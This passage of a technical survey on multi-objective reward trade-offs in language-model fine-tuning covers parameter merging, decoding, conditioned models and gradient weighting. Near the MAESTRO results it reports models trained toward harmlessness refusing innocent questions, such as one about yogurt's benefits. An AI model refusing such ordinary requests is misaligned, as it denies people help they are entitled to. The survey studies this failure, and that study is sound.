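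Suppose both experts begin a response with A 49% of the time and with B 51% of the time. After A, both write the same ending. After B, one writes C 99% of the time and D 1% of the time, and the other does the reverse. At w = 0.5, the exact policy chooses A 83% of the time, because any response that starts with B is very unlikely under one of the experts. Sampling token by token from the rescaled products chooses A only 49% of the time. Picking the token with the highest product at each step always chooses B, although the full response that starts with A has a product almost ten times that of either response that starts with B. Beam search, which keeps several partial responses and compares them later, reduces the problem but does not remove it.

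### Averaging the parameters

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, combine the experts before they write anything. Their recipe is:

1. Fine-tune one expert per reward, all from the same starting model.
2. Average the experts' parameters with coefficients λ and 1 − λ.
3. Try several values of λ on validation prompts and keep the one that suits the user, or simply set λ equal to the user's weight w.

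Parameter averaging may work because experts that start from the same model and move only a short distance may stay in a region where the output changes almost linearly with the parameters, even though a network is highly non-linear in general. Averaging the parameters then roughly averages the logits, the raw scores that the network converts into next-token probabilities. Averaging logits with given weights is the same as raising each expert's probabilities to its weight, multiplying them together and renormalizing, so parameter averaging approximates multi-objective decoding. Shi and colleagues note that the two methods are identical if the experts differ only in a final linear layer.

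Rame and colleagues adopt linear mode connectivity as a working hypothesis, meaning that on every reward the merged model scores at least the weighted average of the experts' scores, with the weights used to merge them. This only puts the merged model on or above the straight line between the experts, and choosing an expert at random for each conversation already reaches that line. They therefore add the stronger hypothesis that the merged models lie on the Pareto front.

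A shared starting point matters because different parameters can produce the same behaviour. For example, an attention layer multiplies two parameter matrices, called the query and key matrices. Reversing the sign of both leaves the layer's output unchanged, but averaging the reversed matrices with the originals gives zeros. Rame and colleagues note that connectivity fails for networks trained from scratch and lacks a full theoretical guarantee even for fine-tuned ones. Shi and colleagues proved that, with a KL penalty, in some cases no average of the experts' parameters gives the best policy for a weighted sum of the rewards.

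### Experts trained on mixes of rewards

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, show how merging can miss the front with two parameters, x and y, and the rewards

r₁ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)² and r₂ = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)²

The experts are at (1, 1) and (3, −1), so their average is (2, 0). The best point for equal weights is (2, −0.6), because the second reward is more sensitive to y. As the weights change, the best point moves along a curve between the experts, while merging gives points on the straight line between them. The average has rewards of −2 and −5. The best point for a weight of 0.7 on the first reward is better on both, with −1.96 and −4.13, so the average lies below the front.

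Their remedy is to train the experts closer to the middle. One expert gets a weight of b on the first reward and 1 − b on the second, and the other expert gets the reverse. (Xie and colleagues call this number β, but it has nothing to do with the KL penalty.) For a user with weight w, the coefficient on the first expert is the one that makes the experts' own weights average to w:

λ = (w − (1 − b)) / (2b − 1)

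With b = 0.6, a user with w = 0.6 gets the first expert unchanged. A user with w = 1 gets coefficients of 3 and −2, which move the merged model well past the first expert, away from the second. The table compares the weighted reward under each method in the two-parameter example.

| Weight w | Best possible | Rewarded Soups | Bone Soups, b = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −2.60 | −3.50 | −2.60 |
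| 0.75 | −2.46 | −3.19 | −2.49 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.87 |

Bone Soups is almost exact in the middle but loses accuracy at the ends, where Rewarded Soups uses an expert directly. A smaller b also makes Bone Soups more fragile, because it magnifies any error in the difference between the experts. As w goes from 0 to 1, the merged model moves 1/(2b − 1) times the distance between the experts, which is five times at b = 0.6 and 1.7 times at b = 0.8.

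Mixed rewards may also produce better experts. When Xie and colleagues trained a question-answering model on factuality alone, it quickly drifted from its starting point and training had to stop early. Experts rewarded mostly for factuality, with some weight on relevance and completeness, trained more steadily and ended with higher factuality.

### The original tests

In 2023, Rame and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of LLaMA-7B to summarise text, one with a reward for completeness and the other with a reward for factuality. They compared merges of the two with models trained on several weightings of both rewards, measuring the area between each method's front and an ideal point, where lower is better. Merging scored 0.367 against 0.340 on news articles, and 1.176 against 1.186 on Reddit posts, so two training runs came close to matching a whole series. Merging also matched weighted training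 in image captioning and beat it in image generation, but fell slightly short in teaching a simulated humanoid to walk. In captioning, averaging the separately trained models' predictions worked better than averaging their parameters, but took twice the computation per caption.

A year later, Shi and colleagues tested multi-objective decoding with Llama 2 models of seven billion parameters. On Reddit summaries, its trade-off front was mostly better than those of Rewarded Soups and weighted training. On the assistant task, it beat Rewarded Soups on every pair of helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, and earned 12.8% more overall reward when all three counted equally. Weighted training still did better on harmlessness and humour. Because the method picks tokens instead of sampling them, they could not measure its KL divergence, so some of the extra reward may have come from moving further from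 the reference model.

They also combined a coding model of seven billion parameters with two general models of 13 billion, which parameter averaging cannot do because the models differ in size. With weights of 0.75, 0.1 and 0.15, the combination solved 45% of a set of programming problems, compared with 42% for the coding model alone. With equal weights it solved 22%, less than any of the three models did alone. These models did not share a reference model and a penalty, so the exact result for whole responses does not apply to them.

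### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Xie and colleagues compared all three methods on Llama 2 7B, using eleven weights for each pair of rewards. Sparsity is the average squared distance between neighbouring models, and spacing is the standard deviation of each model's distance to its nearest neighbour.

| Rewards and measure | Rewarded Soups | Multi-objective decoding | Bone Soups |
|---|---|---|---|
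| Helpful–harmless: hypervolume | 1.06 | 1.08 | 1.24 |
| Sparsity | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Spacing | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Helpful–humorous: hypervolume | 1.12 | 1.09 | 1.24 |
| Sparsity | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Spacing | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Faithful–preferred summaries: hypervolume | 0.61 | 0.62 | 1.12 |
| Sparsity | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Spacing | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Bone Soups had the best hypervolume of the three on every pair, but the least even spacing. Xie and colleagues argue that a wider front naturally raises both sparsity and spacing. That explains only part of the difference for helpfulness and harmlessness, where sparsity increased by 38% and spacing increased from 0.02 to 0.07. Enlarging a front without changing its shape raises spacing in proportion to the enlargement and sparsity by its square, so the enlargement that would produce a 38% increase in sparsity could account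 for an increase of only about 17% in spacing.

Multi-objective decoding had almost the same hypervolume as Rewarded Soups, whereas Shi and colleagues had found a much larger advantage for multi-objective decoding. However, it responded to the weights more reliably. For helpfulness and harmlessness, both rewards moved in the expected direction between every pair of weights, compared with 84% of pairs for Rewarded Soups.

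Bone Soups had an extra advantage in this test because Xie and colleagues also moved its merged models further from the starting model, by an amount tuned on validation data. Lee and colleagues omitted that step when they used both kinds of merging as baselines for a conditioned model. Over five seeds, Bone Soups still had a higher hypervolume than Rewarded Soups, by 8% for harmlessness and helpfulness, 26% for humour and helpfulness, and 59% for summaries. It also did better on the worst-served preference for all three pairs.

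Xie and colleagues found that the choice of b made little difference and often selected 0.6, but Lee and colleagues used 0.7 and saw the front collapse at 0.6. The large coefficients at 0.6 are a likely reason for the collapse.

A merged model can fall short of the straight line between its experts' scores. Tan and colleagues merged two experts based on Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, using equal weights. On the reward models' scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, the experts scored (−0.35, 1.12) and (1.91, −1.23), and the merged model scored (−0.68, −0.09), so the first expert was better on both. When another language model did the scoring, the second expert was better than the merged model on both. Choosing an expert at random for each conversation would have worked better in this case. Merging also did badly for Jiang and colleagues' small summarisers, so a shared starting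 model is not enough to guarantee a good front.

### Choosing an even set after training

Once the experts exist, a new mix needs no training, so a developer can measure many mixes and keep the ones that are evenly spaced. Rame and colleagues already try many coefficients, but to find the best model for one user. The same measurements can serve coverage:

1. Generate responses from many mixes, using the same prompts for all of them, and average both rewards for each.
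2. Discard any mix that another one dominates.
3. Work out what share of the front each mix has reached, as SURF does.
4. For a set of six, keep the mixes closest to 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%.

For the two-response prompt with β = 0.1, the developer can measure exact products at 101 weights, in steps of 0.01, and find the six ideal weights given earlier, rounded to two decimals. This reduces the gap ratio from 314 to 1.03. Eleven weights would not be enough, because the policy jumps from 12% to 50% between w = 0.4 and w = 0.5. The developer can save work by starting with a few mixes and measuring each new one in the longest remaining gap.

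Xie and colleagues evaluated 66 combinations of three rewards, varying the weights in steps of 0.1. From such a set, a developer could choose the models that maximize the smallest distance between any two of them, which is UMOD's criterion. With three rewards, this avoids having to estimate how weights map onto the trade-off surface.

Most of the computation goes into evaluation. Testing 101 mixes on 640 prompts each takes 64,640 responses, about 1.3 times as many as one of Jiang and colleagues' summarisers generated in its 12 passes over the training posts, if each pass produced one response per post. Unlike training, though, evaluation doesn't require updating the model. Noise also makes the six chosen mixes look more evenly spaced than they are, so the developer should measure them again on new prompts. It is also worth training one model at an intermediate weight to check that the mixes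 are not well below the front.

Merging takes much less training time than separate runs at every weight. Lee and colleagues trained the two experts of Rewarded Soups in 18.5 hours on a GPU, less than a fifth of the time they needed for separate runs at eleven weights. Bone Soups took at least 18.8 hours, plus the time to choose b. To choose it, Xie and colleagues train experts for three values of b, each for a fifth of the usual steps, for a total of 60% of the steps needed to train one full set.

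Parameter averaging is more efficient at inference than multi-objective decoding. A merged model takes the same memory and computation per token as any single model, although each mix in use needs its own merged copy. Multi-objective decoding has to keep every expert in memory and run all of them for every token, so each token takes one forward pass (a run through the network) per reward. Storing the experts as LoRA adapters on one shared model saves most of the extra memory but doesn't reduce the number of passes. However, multi-objective decoding can use different reward weights for each user without a new copy of the model.

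## One model that takes the weights as input

Merging still requires a separate expert for each reward, and the merged models themselves are never trained. A conditioned model needs only one training run. It receives the desired trade-off along with the prompt, is trained on many trade-offs, and can then be given any of them. *One Model for All* (2026) calls this property controllability and uses the word alignment only for training towards one fixed preference. Conditioning is older than language models, and Lee and colleagues trace it to reinforcement learning research from 2011.

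### Ways to state the trade-off

Rewards-in-Context, a method from 2024, puts target scores in the prompt. The developer scores a set of responses with each reward model, writes the scores into the prompts, and trains the model to reproduce the responses. The developer can later choose a trade-off by writing the desired scores into the prompt. Users who want to specify weights instead must convert them to scores, and *UC-MOA* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this linearly. If a reward ranges from −2 to 2 in the training data, a weight of 0.75 becomes a target of 1, and 0.25 becomes a target of −1.

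Target scores could in principle solve the spacing problem, because they specify a position on the front rather than a slope. If the model hit its targets, evenly spaced targets along the front would give evenly spaced results. But the developer would need to know where the front is. *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a request to summarise *Romeo and Juliet* with a helpfulness of 10 and a verbosity of 1. There may be no response that achieves both, and the model's behaviour is then unpredictable. Targets can also be too low. On the quarter circle from earlier sections, the straight-line conversion turns equal weights into a target of (0.5, 0.5), although (0.71, 0.71) is achievable.

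Wang and colleagues' method, Directional Preference Alignment, avoids unreachable targets by specifying a direction in the space of rewards. The direction is a set of weights whose squares add up to one, such as 0.8 for helpfulness and −0.6 for verbosity, where the negative weight favors brevity. In each round, the model writes several responses for each prompt and direction, the program keeps the one with the highest weighted sum of rewards, and the model trains on the responses kept.

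Directions give slightly more even coverage than weights. On a smooth front, the distance travelled per unit of angle is R, the radius of the best-fitting circle, without the factor w² + (1 − w)² that appears when the developer varies the weight. Five evenly spaced directions therefore select five evenly spaced points on the quarter circle. But that factor changes the speed by at most a factor of two, so using directions does little to correct the uneven coverage caused by sharp bends and long straight stretches.

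Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, write the weights themselves into the prompt. Their method, MO-ODPO, repeats four steps:

1. Draw a set of weights, round them to one decimal place, and put them before the prompt, for example as "Helpfulness: 0.8, Harmlessness: 0.2".
2. Have the current policy write two responses.
3. Score both with the reward models, which do not see the weights, and label the response with the higher weighted sum as preferred.
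4. Update the policy with the ordinary DPO loss.

The label depends only on which of the two sums is larger, so a reward on a much larger scale than the others would determine nearly every label. Gupta and colleagues therefore rescale all rewards to roughly 0 to 1.

Cheng and colleagues argue that language models read numbers too poorly to follow prompts full of scores, since some cannot tell whether 9.11 or 9.8 is larger. They replace the scores with a single symbol. Before training, they create about ten functions that each combine the rewards differently and never fall when a reward rises. Each training response gets the symbol of the function under which it ranks highest relative to other responses. When a user states weights, the program converts them to target scores and picks the symbol whose function has the highest value at those scores. Training took 11.3 GPU hours on the assistant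 task, compared with 20.3 for Rewards-in-Context. But there are only about ten symbols, so many different weights must give the same behaviour.

Other methods put the weights inside the network. Panacea (2024) uses them as scaling factors in every layer of a LoRA adapter. Conditional Language Policy (2024) keeps separate copies of some parameters for each reward and averages them in proportion to the weights. It resembles Rewarded Soups, but trains the averaged model at many settings of the weights. In *HyperDPO* (Ren, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), two small networks turn the weights into a mask that strengthens or weakens eight trained vectors placed before the prompt. Training a seven-billion-parameter model this way took about 2.4 hours, compared with 26 hours to train a separate DPO model for each weighting tested, and reached almost the same hypervolume. However, Ren and colleagues calculated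 the hypervolume from prediction errors on existing comparisons, not from responses the model wrote.

Putting the weights in the prompt is the simplest option to deploy, because the same parameters serve every user. Gupta and colleagues point out that recombining parameters for each query takes a lot of computation when users want different weights.

### Which weights the model practises on

A conditioned model accepts any weight but learns only from those it meets in training. Several methods draw them from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces non-negative numbers that add up to one. It has one parameter per reward, called a concentration. If both concentrations equal α, the probability of drawing a weight near w is proportional to

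w^(α−1) · (1 − w)^(α−1)

At α = 1, every weight is equally likely. A lower α favours the extremes and a higher α favours the middle:

| Concentration α | Weights below 0.1 or above 0.9 | Weights between 0.4 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% | 13% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 47% |

With α = 5, one pass over 30,000 prompts would include only about 50 with a weight below 0.1 or above 0.9. If the concentrations differ, the distribution favors the reward with the higher concentration. Concentrations of 3 and 1, for example, give the first reward an average weight of 0.75.

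Gupta and colleagues found that the best concentration α depends on the task, with 1.0 working best for helpfulness and harmlessness and 0.7 for Reddit summaries. On the first task, a low α produced a model that could be helpful or harmless but could not balance the two. On the second, a high α produced a model that stayed near one point of the front whatever weights it received, probably because a model trained on mostly similar weights gains little from using them.

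If a single model could learn the best policy for every weight, the distribution the weights are drawn from would not affect the optimum, as long as every region had nonzero probability. In practice, training is short and all weights share the same parameters, so improving the policy at one weight can make it worse at another. Suppose 10% of the draws fall in a difficult region. A change to the policy that gains 0.1 everywhere else and loses 0.1 in that region raises the average by 0.08, so training on the average favours it. Lee and colleagues prove more generally that whenever the region receives less than half of the draws, the average can improve while results get worse at the weights where the policy already does worst.

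### An adversary that chooses the weights

Lee and colleagues' own method, MAESTRO, changes the distribution during training. One update rule adjusts the policy to raise the average weighted reward. Another, called the adversary, adjusts the concentrations to lower it, which makes training draw more of the weights at which the policy scores badly. Both concentrations start at 1, and each round has five steps:

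1. Draw eight sets of weights from the current distribution and attach each to a prompt, in a form such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." Further text describes each objective.
2. Have the policy respond to the eight prompts, and convert each reward into a score between 0 and 1 that shows how the response compares with the other seven.
3. Combine each response's scores using its own weights. Call the result R, and the average of R over the eight responses b.
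4. Update each concentration αᵢ to make weights with low R more likely.
5. Draw 64 new sets of weights from the updated distribution, and train the policy on them with PPO and the ordinary weighted rewards.

Step 4 first estimates how a small increase in αᵢ would change the average of R. The estimate is

gᵢ = average of (R − b) · (log wᵢ − ψ(αᵢ) + ψ(α₁ + α₂))

where ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. The program then multiplies αᵢ by exp(−η gᵢ), with η = 0.1 for two rewards, and keeps the result between 0.001 and 100.

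For example, suppose there are only two responses, one with weights (0.9, 0.1) and R = 0.4, and the other with weights (0.2, 0.8) and R = 0.6. The policy did worse when the first reward had more weight. With both concentrations at 1, the digamma terms add up to 1, so g₁ = −0.075 and g₂ = 0.104. The concentrations become 1.008 and 0.990, and the average weight on the first reward rises from 0.500 to 0.504. One round barely changes the distribution, but a pass over 30,000 prompts has about 470 rounds.

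The adversary could instead pick the single worst weight each time. Lee and colleagues avoid this because training would then improve the model only at that weight, and would jump to another as soon as that one became the worst. A Dirichlet distribution always covers a range of weights, but with two rewards it can have only one peak between the ends, so it cannot concentrate on two separate difficult regions there, such as those around 0.3 and 0.7.

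### Results and training cost

Lee and colleagues tested MAESTRO with LLaMA-2-7B, updating only a LoRA adapter. They used two sets of assistant prompts and the Reddit summaries. One set, HH-RLHF, comes from data Bai and colleagues collected at Anthropic. The other, BeaverTails, consists largely of requests that a model should refuse. The table averages five training runs per method and uses BeaverTails for the assistant objectives. "Lowest return" is the lowest weighted reward across eleven weights.

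| Rewards and measure | Rewarded Soups | Bone Soups | Rewards-in-Context | Panacea | MAESTRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless–helpful: hypervolume | 8.79 | 9.48 | 6.60 | 7.72 | 10.59 |
| Lowest return | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.76 |
| Humorous–helpful: hypervolume | 5.54 | 6.98 | 4.55 | 4.46 | 8.87 |
| Lowest return | 0.35 | 0.67 | −0.05 | 0.20 | 1.08 |
| Good–faithful summaries: hypervolume | 0.92 | 1.47 | 1.32 | 0.79 | 1.48 |
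| Lowest return | −0.27 | −0.18 | −0.24 | −0.62 | −0.28 |

MAESTRO's lead on the assistant task is much larger than the variation between runs. On summaries, it ties with Bone Soups on hypervolume and does worse at the worst-served weight. The two summary rewards hardly conflict. They ranked pairs of responses the same way 44% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance, while the harmlessness and helpfulness rewards agreed only 26% of the time. With a different reward model for summary quality, MAESTRO gave almost the same responses at every weight, and even separately trained models spread out only slightly.

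In plots, MAESTRO's front also matches or exceeds that of eleven models trained separately, one at each weight. In theory, no conditioned model can beat the best separate model at that model's weight under the same objective, so where MAESTRO does better, the separate runs had probably not reached their optimum.

MAESTRO's advantage in training cost is large. Lee and colleagues measured the time on one A100 graphics processor for harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails:

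| Method | GPU hours |
|---|---|
| Eleven separate runs | 101.94 |
| Panacea | 20.37 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 20.12 |
| Bone Soups | at least 18.78 |
| Rewarded Soups | 18.53 |
| MAESTRO | 8.95 |

The separate runs averaged 9.3 hours each, so MAESTRO covers the whole range of weights in about the time it takes to train at one setting. The saving comes mainly from conditioning on the weights, and any fixed distribution would save a similar amount. MAESTRO's own contribution is that the developer doesn't have to search for a good distribution.

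An ablation on HH-RLHF tests the adversary's contribution by replacing it with fixed distributions with concentrations of 0.5, 1 or 5. A concentration of 5 was the best of the three for harmlessness and helpfulness but the worst for humour and helpfulness, where the front collapsed. MAESTRO matched or beat all three on both pairs, with a modest advantage on the first and a large one on the second. A developer could try all three fixed distributions in about 27 hours, far less time than eleven separate runs would take, but none of them covered the difficult regions on the second pair.

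MAESTRO stayed ahead when Lee and colleagues rescored the responses with reward models not used in training. The Rewards-in-Context front collapsed, which suggests that the method had learned the quirks of particular reward models. The new scores also revealed a fault in the original harmlessness reward for HH-RLHF. When harmlessness had a high weight, models refused innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The original reward model rewarded these refusals but the new one did not, so the half of every method's front that favored harmlessness got worse on both rewards. BeaverTails gives a cleaner comparison because refusal is usually the right response there.

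The trained model seems to have learned to follow stated weights in general. Lee and colleagues trained it on one pair of objectives, then changed only the prompt to name the other pair. Its responses covered four to five times the range they had covered with the same prompts before reinforcement learning.

Conditioning works better in some settings than in others. When Lee and colleagues reimplemented MO-ODPO with LLaMA-2-7B and a LoRA adapter, its front stayed collapsed even after four passes over the data. Gupta and colleagues, who trained all the parameters of PaLM 2, found that the spread was small after one pass but grew with further training. Lee and colleagues attribute the collapse to their own setting, not to the method.

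### Hard weights and under-trained weights

MAESTRO samples weights with low returns more often, but a low return does not show that the model needs more training there. For the prompt with two possible responses, which earn (1, 0) and (0, 1), the highest possible return is 0.9 at w = 0.9 and 0.5 at w = 0.5. Suppose a model earns 0.7 at w = 0.9 and 0.5 at w = 0.5. Its return is lower at w = 0.5, where it cannot improve, than at w = 0.9, where it could still gain 0.2.

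Comparing responses within a batch does not remove this problem. If a large batch is split evenly between the two kinds of response, a perfect policy scores 0.59 at w = 0.9 and 0.50 at w = 0.5 in step 3, so the adversary would still move towards the middle. Lee and colleagues observed far lower returns near equal weights than at the ends and inferred that the adversary concentrates on real conflicts between the objectives, but a fully trained model would show the same pattern.

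The ablation gives some reason to think that MAESTRO does more than favour the middle. A fixed concentration of 5 also favours the middle, and it failed on humour and helpfulness, where MAESTRO did best. The adversary may have moved away from the middle on that pair, or starting with uniform weights and changing them gradually may have helped. Lee and colleagues call the adversary's update a heuristic because its comparative scores are not the exact quantity in their theory.

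A better target for the adversary would be the shortfall, which is the best achievable return at a weight minus the model's return there. Measuring it exactly requires a separate training run at every weight, which conditioning avoids. But a developer can detect some shortfalls using the conditioned model alone. Suppose the model earns average rewards of (0.6, 0.3) when given w = 0.8, and (0.7, 0.25) when given w = 0.7. A user with a weight of 0.8 gets a return of 0.54 from the first setting and 0.61 from the second, so the model can do better at 0.8 than it does, and more training there should help. If no other setting does better, the test is inconclusive, because the model may be equally under-trained at all of them.

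Mao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus*, use neighbouring settings to improve responses. They took a seven-billion-parameter model trained with Directional Preference Alignment and generated responses for five directions within 30 degrees of the user's. They kept the response with the highest weighted reward in the user's direction and compared it with the best of five responses generated for that direction alone. On one dataset, GPT-4o-mini preferred the response from the neighbouring directions in 55% of cases when the user's direction was close to those common in training, and in 69% when it was the furthest from them of those tested.

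Under-training in unusual directions could explain part of this pattern, but not all of it, because two models that had never trained on directions also did better with this method. Using five different directions also produces more varied candidates, which makes a very good one more likely.

### Even service does not mean even spacing

A conditioned model could behave exactly like a separately trained model at every weight and still leave large gaps between neighbouring points on the frontier. In the two-response example with β = 0.1, six evenly spaced weights would give such a model a gap ratio of 314. MAESTRO's objective contains no term for the distance between neighbouring points, so if its adversary found no shortfall at any weight, it would not push the model to change the gaps.

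Gupta and colleagues describe MO-ODPO's points as evenly spaced across the front, judging from plots for two tasks with α chosen separately for each. As in separate training, the front can be fairly even when different prompts switch behaviour at different weights. Imperfect conditioning can also smooth the spacing, since a model that does not fully distinguish a weight of 0.4 from 0.5 will change more gradually than the best policies would. A model smoothed in this way loses some reward at each weight.

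### Asking for corrected weights

The developer can correct the spacing after training, because a conditioned model accepts new weights without retraining. As with merged models, the developer measures both rewards at many settings and calculates Φ(w), the share of the front covered at each weight. A user then chooses a position on the front, such as 40% of the way along. The program looks up the weight at which Φ equals 0.4 and writes it into the prompt without showing it to the user.

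For the two-response prompt, weights in whole percentages are precise enough, as they were for combining experts. But the model must respond differently to 48% and 52%, and a model trained on weights with one decimal place was not trained on either. In this example, 38% of the front lies between weights of 0.4 and 0.5. If the model treats every weight in that interval as one of the two ends, no correction will fill the gap. Cheng and colleagues' doubts about how well language models read numbers matter most here. The developer can check whether the model distinguishes these weights by measuring its results at a few of them.

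A correction also cannot recover behaviour that the model never learned. When MO-ODPO produced only helpful or only harmless responses, no setting could select anything in between. The developer would have to change the training distribution, and could use Φ to do this by choosing positions evenly along the front and converting them to weights. The model would then train more on weights where behaviour changes quickly. In the two-response example, 76% of the weights would fall between 0.4 and 0.6, and only 0.5% would fall below 0.2 or above 0.8. Drawing half of the weights uniformly would give the model more training near 0 and 1. Since the model changes as it trains, the developer would have to keep updating Φ, as SURF does for separate models.

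Such a correction evenly spaces the rewards averaged over the prompts used to measure Φ. The response to a single prompt may still change abruptly as the user moves along the front, and a different mix of prompts may need a different correction.

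## Replacing fixed weights during training

A conditioned model still learns from weighted sums, because each training prompt comes with its own weights. Other methods adjust the weights as the model improves, combine the objectives' gradients, or choose training data by its position on the front. Most of them aim to improve a single model, which can push the front outwards but does not by itself fill its gaps.

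### Changing the weights as training proceeds

Objectives need different amounts of training. When Lu and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics problems for brevity alone, its responses reached their shortest at about step 165. A model trained for clarity alone kept improving until after step 240. With fixed weights, some training effort continues to go to objectives that have already levelled off.

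Their first method keeps the user's weights but gives larger rewards when the front advances. After each training step, the program tests the model on validation problems and calculates ΔHV, the hypervolume that the new scores add to those of the best earlier checkpoints. In the next step, it multiplies every weighted reward by

0.5 + 1.5 tanh(ΔHV)

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1, so the factor is 0.5 if the model has not extended the front and approaches 2 as the extension grows. The minimum is 0.5 because rewards of zero made responses longer and less accurate.

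The factor is the same for every objective, so it changes the size of a training step but not the trade-off. Under GRPO even the size hardly changes, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels a factor that all rewards share. Unless Lu and colleagues switched this division off, the differences in their GRPO results are mostly variation between similar runs. With half the weight on accuracy, for example, the method averaged 85.0% accuracy and 619 tokens per response, compared with 83.2% and 701 tokens for fixed weights. Under REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm, the method improved accuracy, length and clarity with two of the three weightings but lowered accuracy and clarity with equal weights. Lu and colleagues reported only the fastest-converging of three REINFORCE runs per setting.

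Their second method needs no weights from the user. Each reward has a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises it fastest. Suppose a model has only two parameters, and the gradients of two rewards are g₁ = (3, 1) and g₂ = (−1, 1). The inner product of a step and a gradient, found by multiplying matching coordinates and adding, gives the rate at which the step raises that reward. The method calculates each gradient's inner product with the sum of all the gradients:

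- For the first reward, I₁ = (3, 1) · (2, 2) = 8.
- For the second, I₂ = (−1, 1) · (2, 2) = 0.

It then multiplies each weight by exp(ηIᵢ/μ), where η is a learning rate and μ limits the change, and rescales the weights so they add up to one. With equal starting weights and η/μ = 0.1, the new weights are 0.69 and 0.31. An objective gains weight if it still has a large gradient or if improving it also helps the others.

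With GRPO, this method averaged 83.6% accuracy and 650 tokens per response. The three fixed weightings had almost the same accuracy but used 831 to 861 tokens. With REINFORCE, its accuracy was 80.2%, compared with at most 76.4% for the fixed weightings. The weight on brevity soon fell to about 0.2, while the weight on accuracy kept rising.

However, each run follows one path from equal starting weights, and a user cannot ask for a different trade-off. The reported fronts consist of checkpoints along these paths, and their spacing is shown only in plots. Gains were also limited for two other models from Mistral and Meta, for which shorter responses meant lower accuracy. The method therefore seems to help most when the objectives hardly conflict, which is also when there is little front to cover.

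### The minimum-norm step

Multiple-gradient descent looks for a step that raises every reward. It chooses the weighted average of the gradients with the smallest length, or norm. For two rewards, the weight on the first gradient is

α = (g₂ · g₂ − g₁ · g₂) / ‖g₁ − g₂‖²

with values below 0 or above 1 moved to the nearest limit. In the example, g₂ · g₂ = 2, g₁ · g₂ = −2 and ‖g₁ − g₂‖² = 16, so α = 0.25. The step is 0.25 × (3, 1) + 0.75 × (−1, 1) = (0, 1), which raises both rewards at a rate of 1. Equal weights would give the step (1, 1), which raises the first reward at a rate of 4 and leaves the second unchanged.

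If the shortest average has length zero, no small step can improve both rewards. The model is then Pareto-stationary, and training stops.

The point where the model stops depends on where it started, because the rule has no input for the user's preferences. Suppose the rewards are r₁ = −(x − 1)² − y² and r₂ = −(x + 1)² − y². The Pareto-optimal points lie between x = −1 and x = 1 on the line y = 0. At the point (0.5, 2), the gradients are (1, −4) and (−3, −4), and their shortest weighted average is (0, −4). The model therefore moves straight down and stops at (0.5, 0). A run that starts at x = −0.2 ends at x = −0.2. Developers normally start every fine-tuning run from the same model, so repeating the run gives roughly the same point on the Pareto front.

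### Adjusting for the length of each gradient

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, point out two faults in the minimum-norm step. It improves the objectives at the same rate even if one is nearly finished and another has far to go. It also gives most weight to the shortest gradient, which often belongs to the objective that needs the least work. Their method, GAPO, first divides each gradient by its length raised to the power p, and then finds the shortest average. Each reward then rises in proportion to its original gradient's length to the power p. In the example, the methods compare as follows:

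| Method | Step | Rate for r₁ | Rate for r₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | (1, 1) | 4 | 0 |
| Minimum norm | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| GAPO, p = 1 | (0.12, 0.51) | 0.87 | 0.39 |
| GAPO, p = 2 | (0.1, 0.2) | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The ratio between the two rates matters more than their size, which the developer can change with the learning rate.

To save memory, Li and colleagues use only the gradients of the model's last layer. A step that improves both objectives when only that layer changes may not improve both when the other layers change too.

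They trained Mistral-7B on the PKU-SafeRLHF data, with the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. The table gives average scores on the test prompts, with the cost reversed so that higher is better.

| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmless responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69% |
| Helpfulness reward only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 39% |
| Harmlessness reward only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99% |
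| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 68% |
| Minimum norm | 7.34 | 5.94 | 80% |
| GAPO, p = 1 | 7.48 | 7.92 | 84% |
| GAPO, p = 2 | 7.67 | 6.81 | 82% |

Both versions of GAPO beat the plain minimum-norm step on both rewards. Safe RLHF barely improved harmlessness, probably because the starting model already nearly met the method's limit. The comparison includes no model trained with fixed weights, and each GAPO result is a single point on the trade-off frontier.

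Li and colleagues add user preferences in a version called P-GAPO to produce several points on the trade-off frontier. It scales both gradients to length one, multiplies them by λ and 1 − λ, and adds them, without the minimum-norm step. The result is no longer guaranteed to improve both rewards, and in the example the first reward falls when λ = 0.2.

P-GAPO's preferences also do not fix a position on the front. At a point on the front, the two gradients point in opposite directions, so after scaling they cancel only if λ = 0.5. With exact gradients and any other λ, the model would keep moving along the front towards the end that is best for the favoured reward. Noisy gradients and a limited number of steps stop it earlier, so the spacing of models along the front depends on both of these as well as on λ.

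Li and colleagues trained P-GAPO with λ at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. It mostly did better than weighted-sum training at 0.4 and 0.6, and slightly worse at 0.2 and 0.8. Both methods' fronts dominated the Rewarded Soups front. Li and colleagues plot these fronts but report no measure of spacing.

### Advantages instead of gradients

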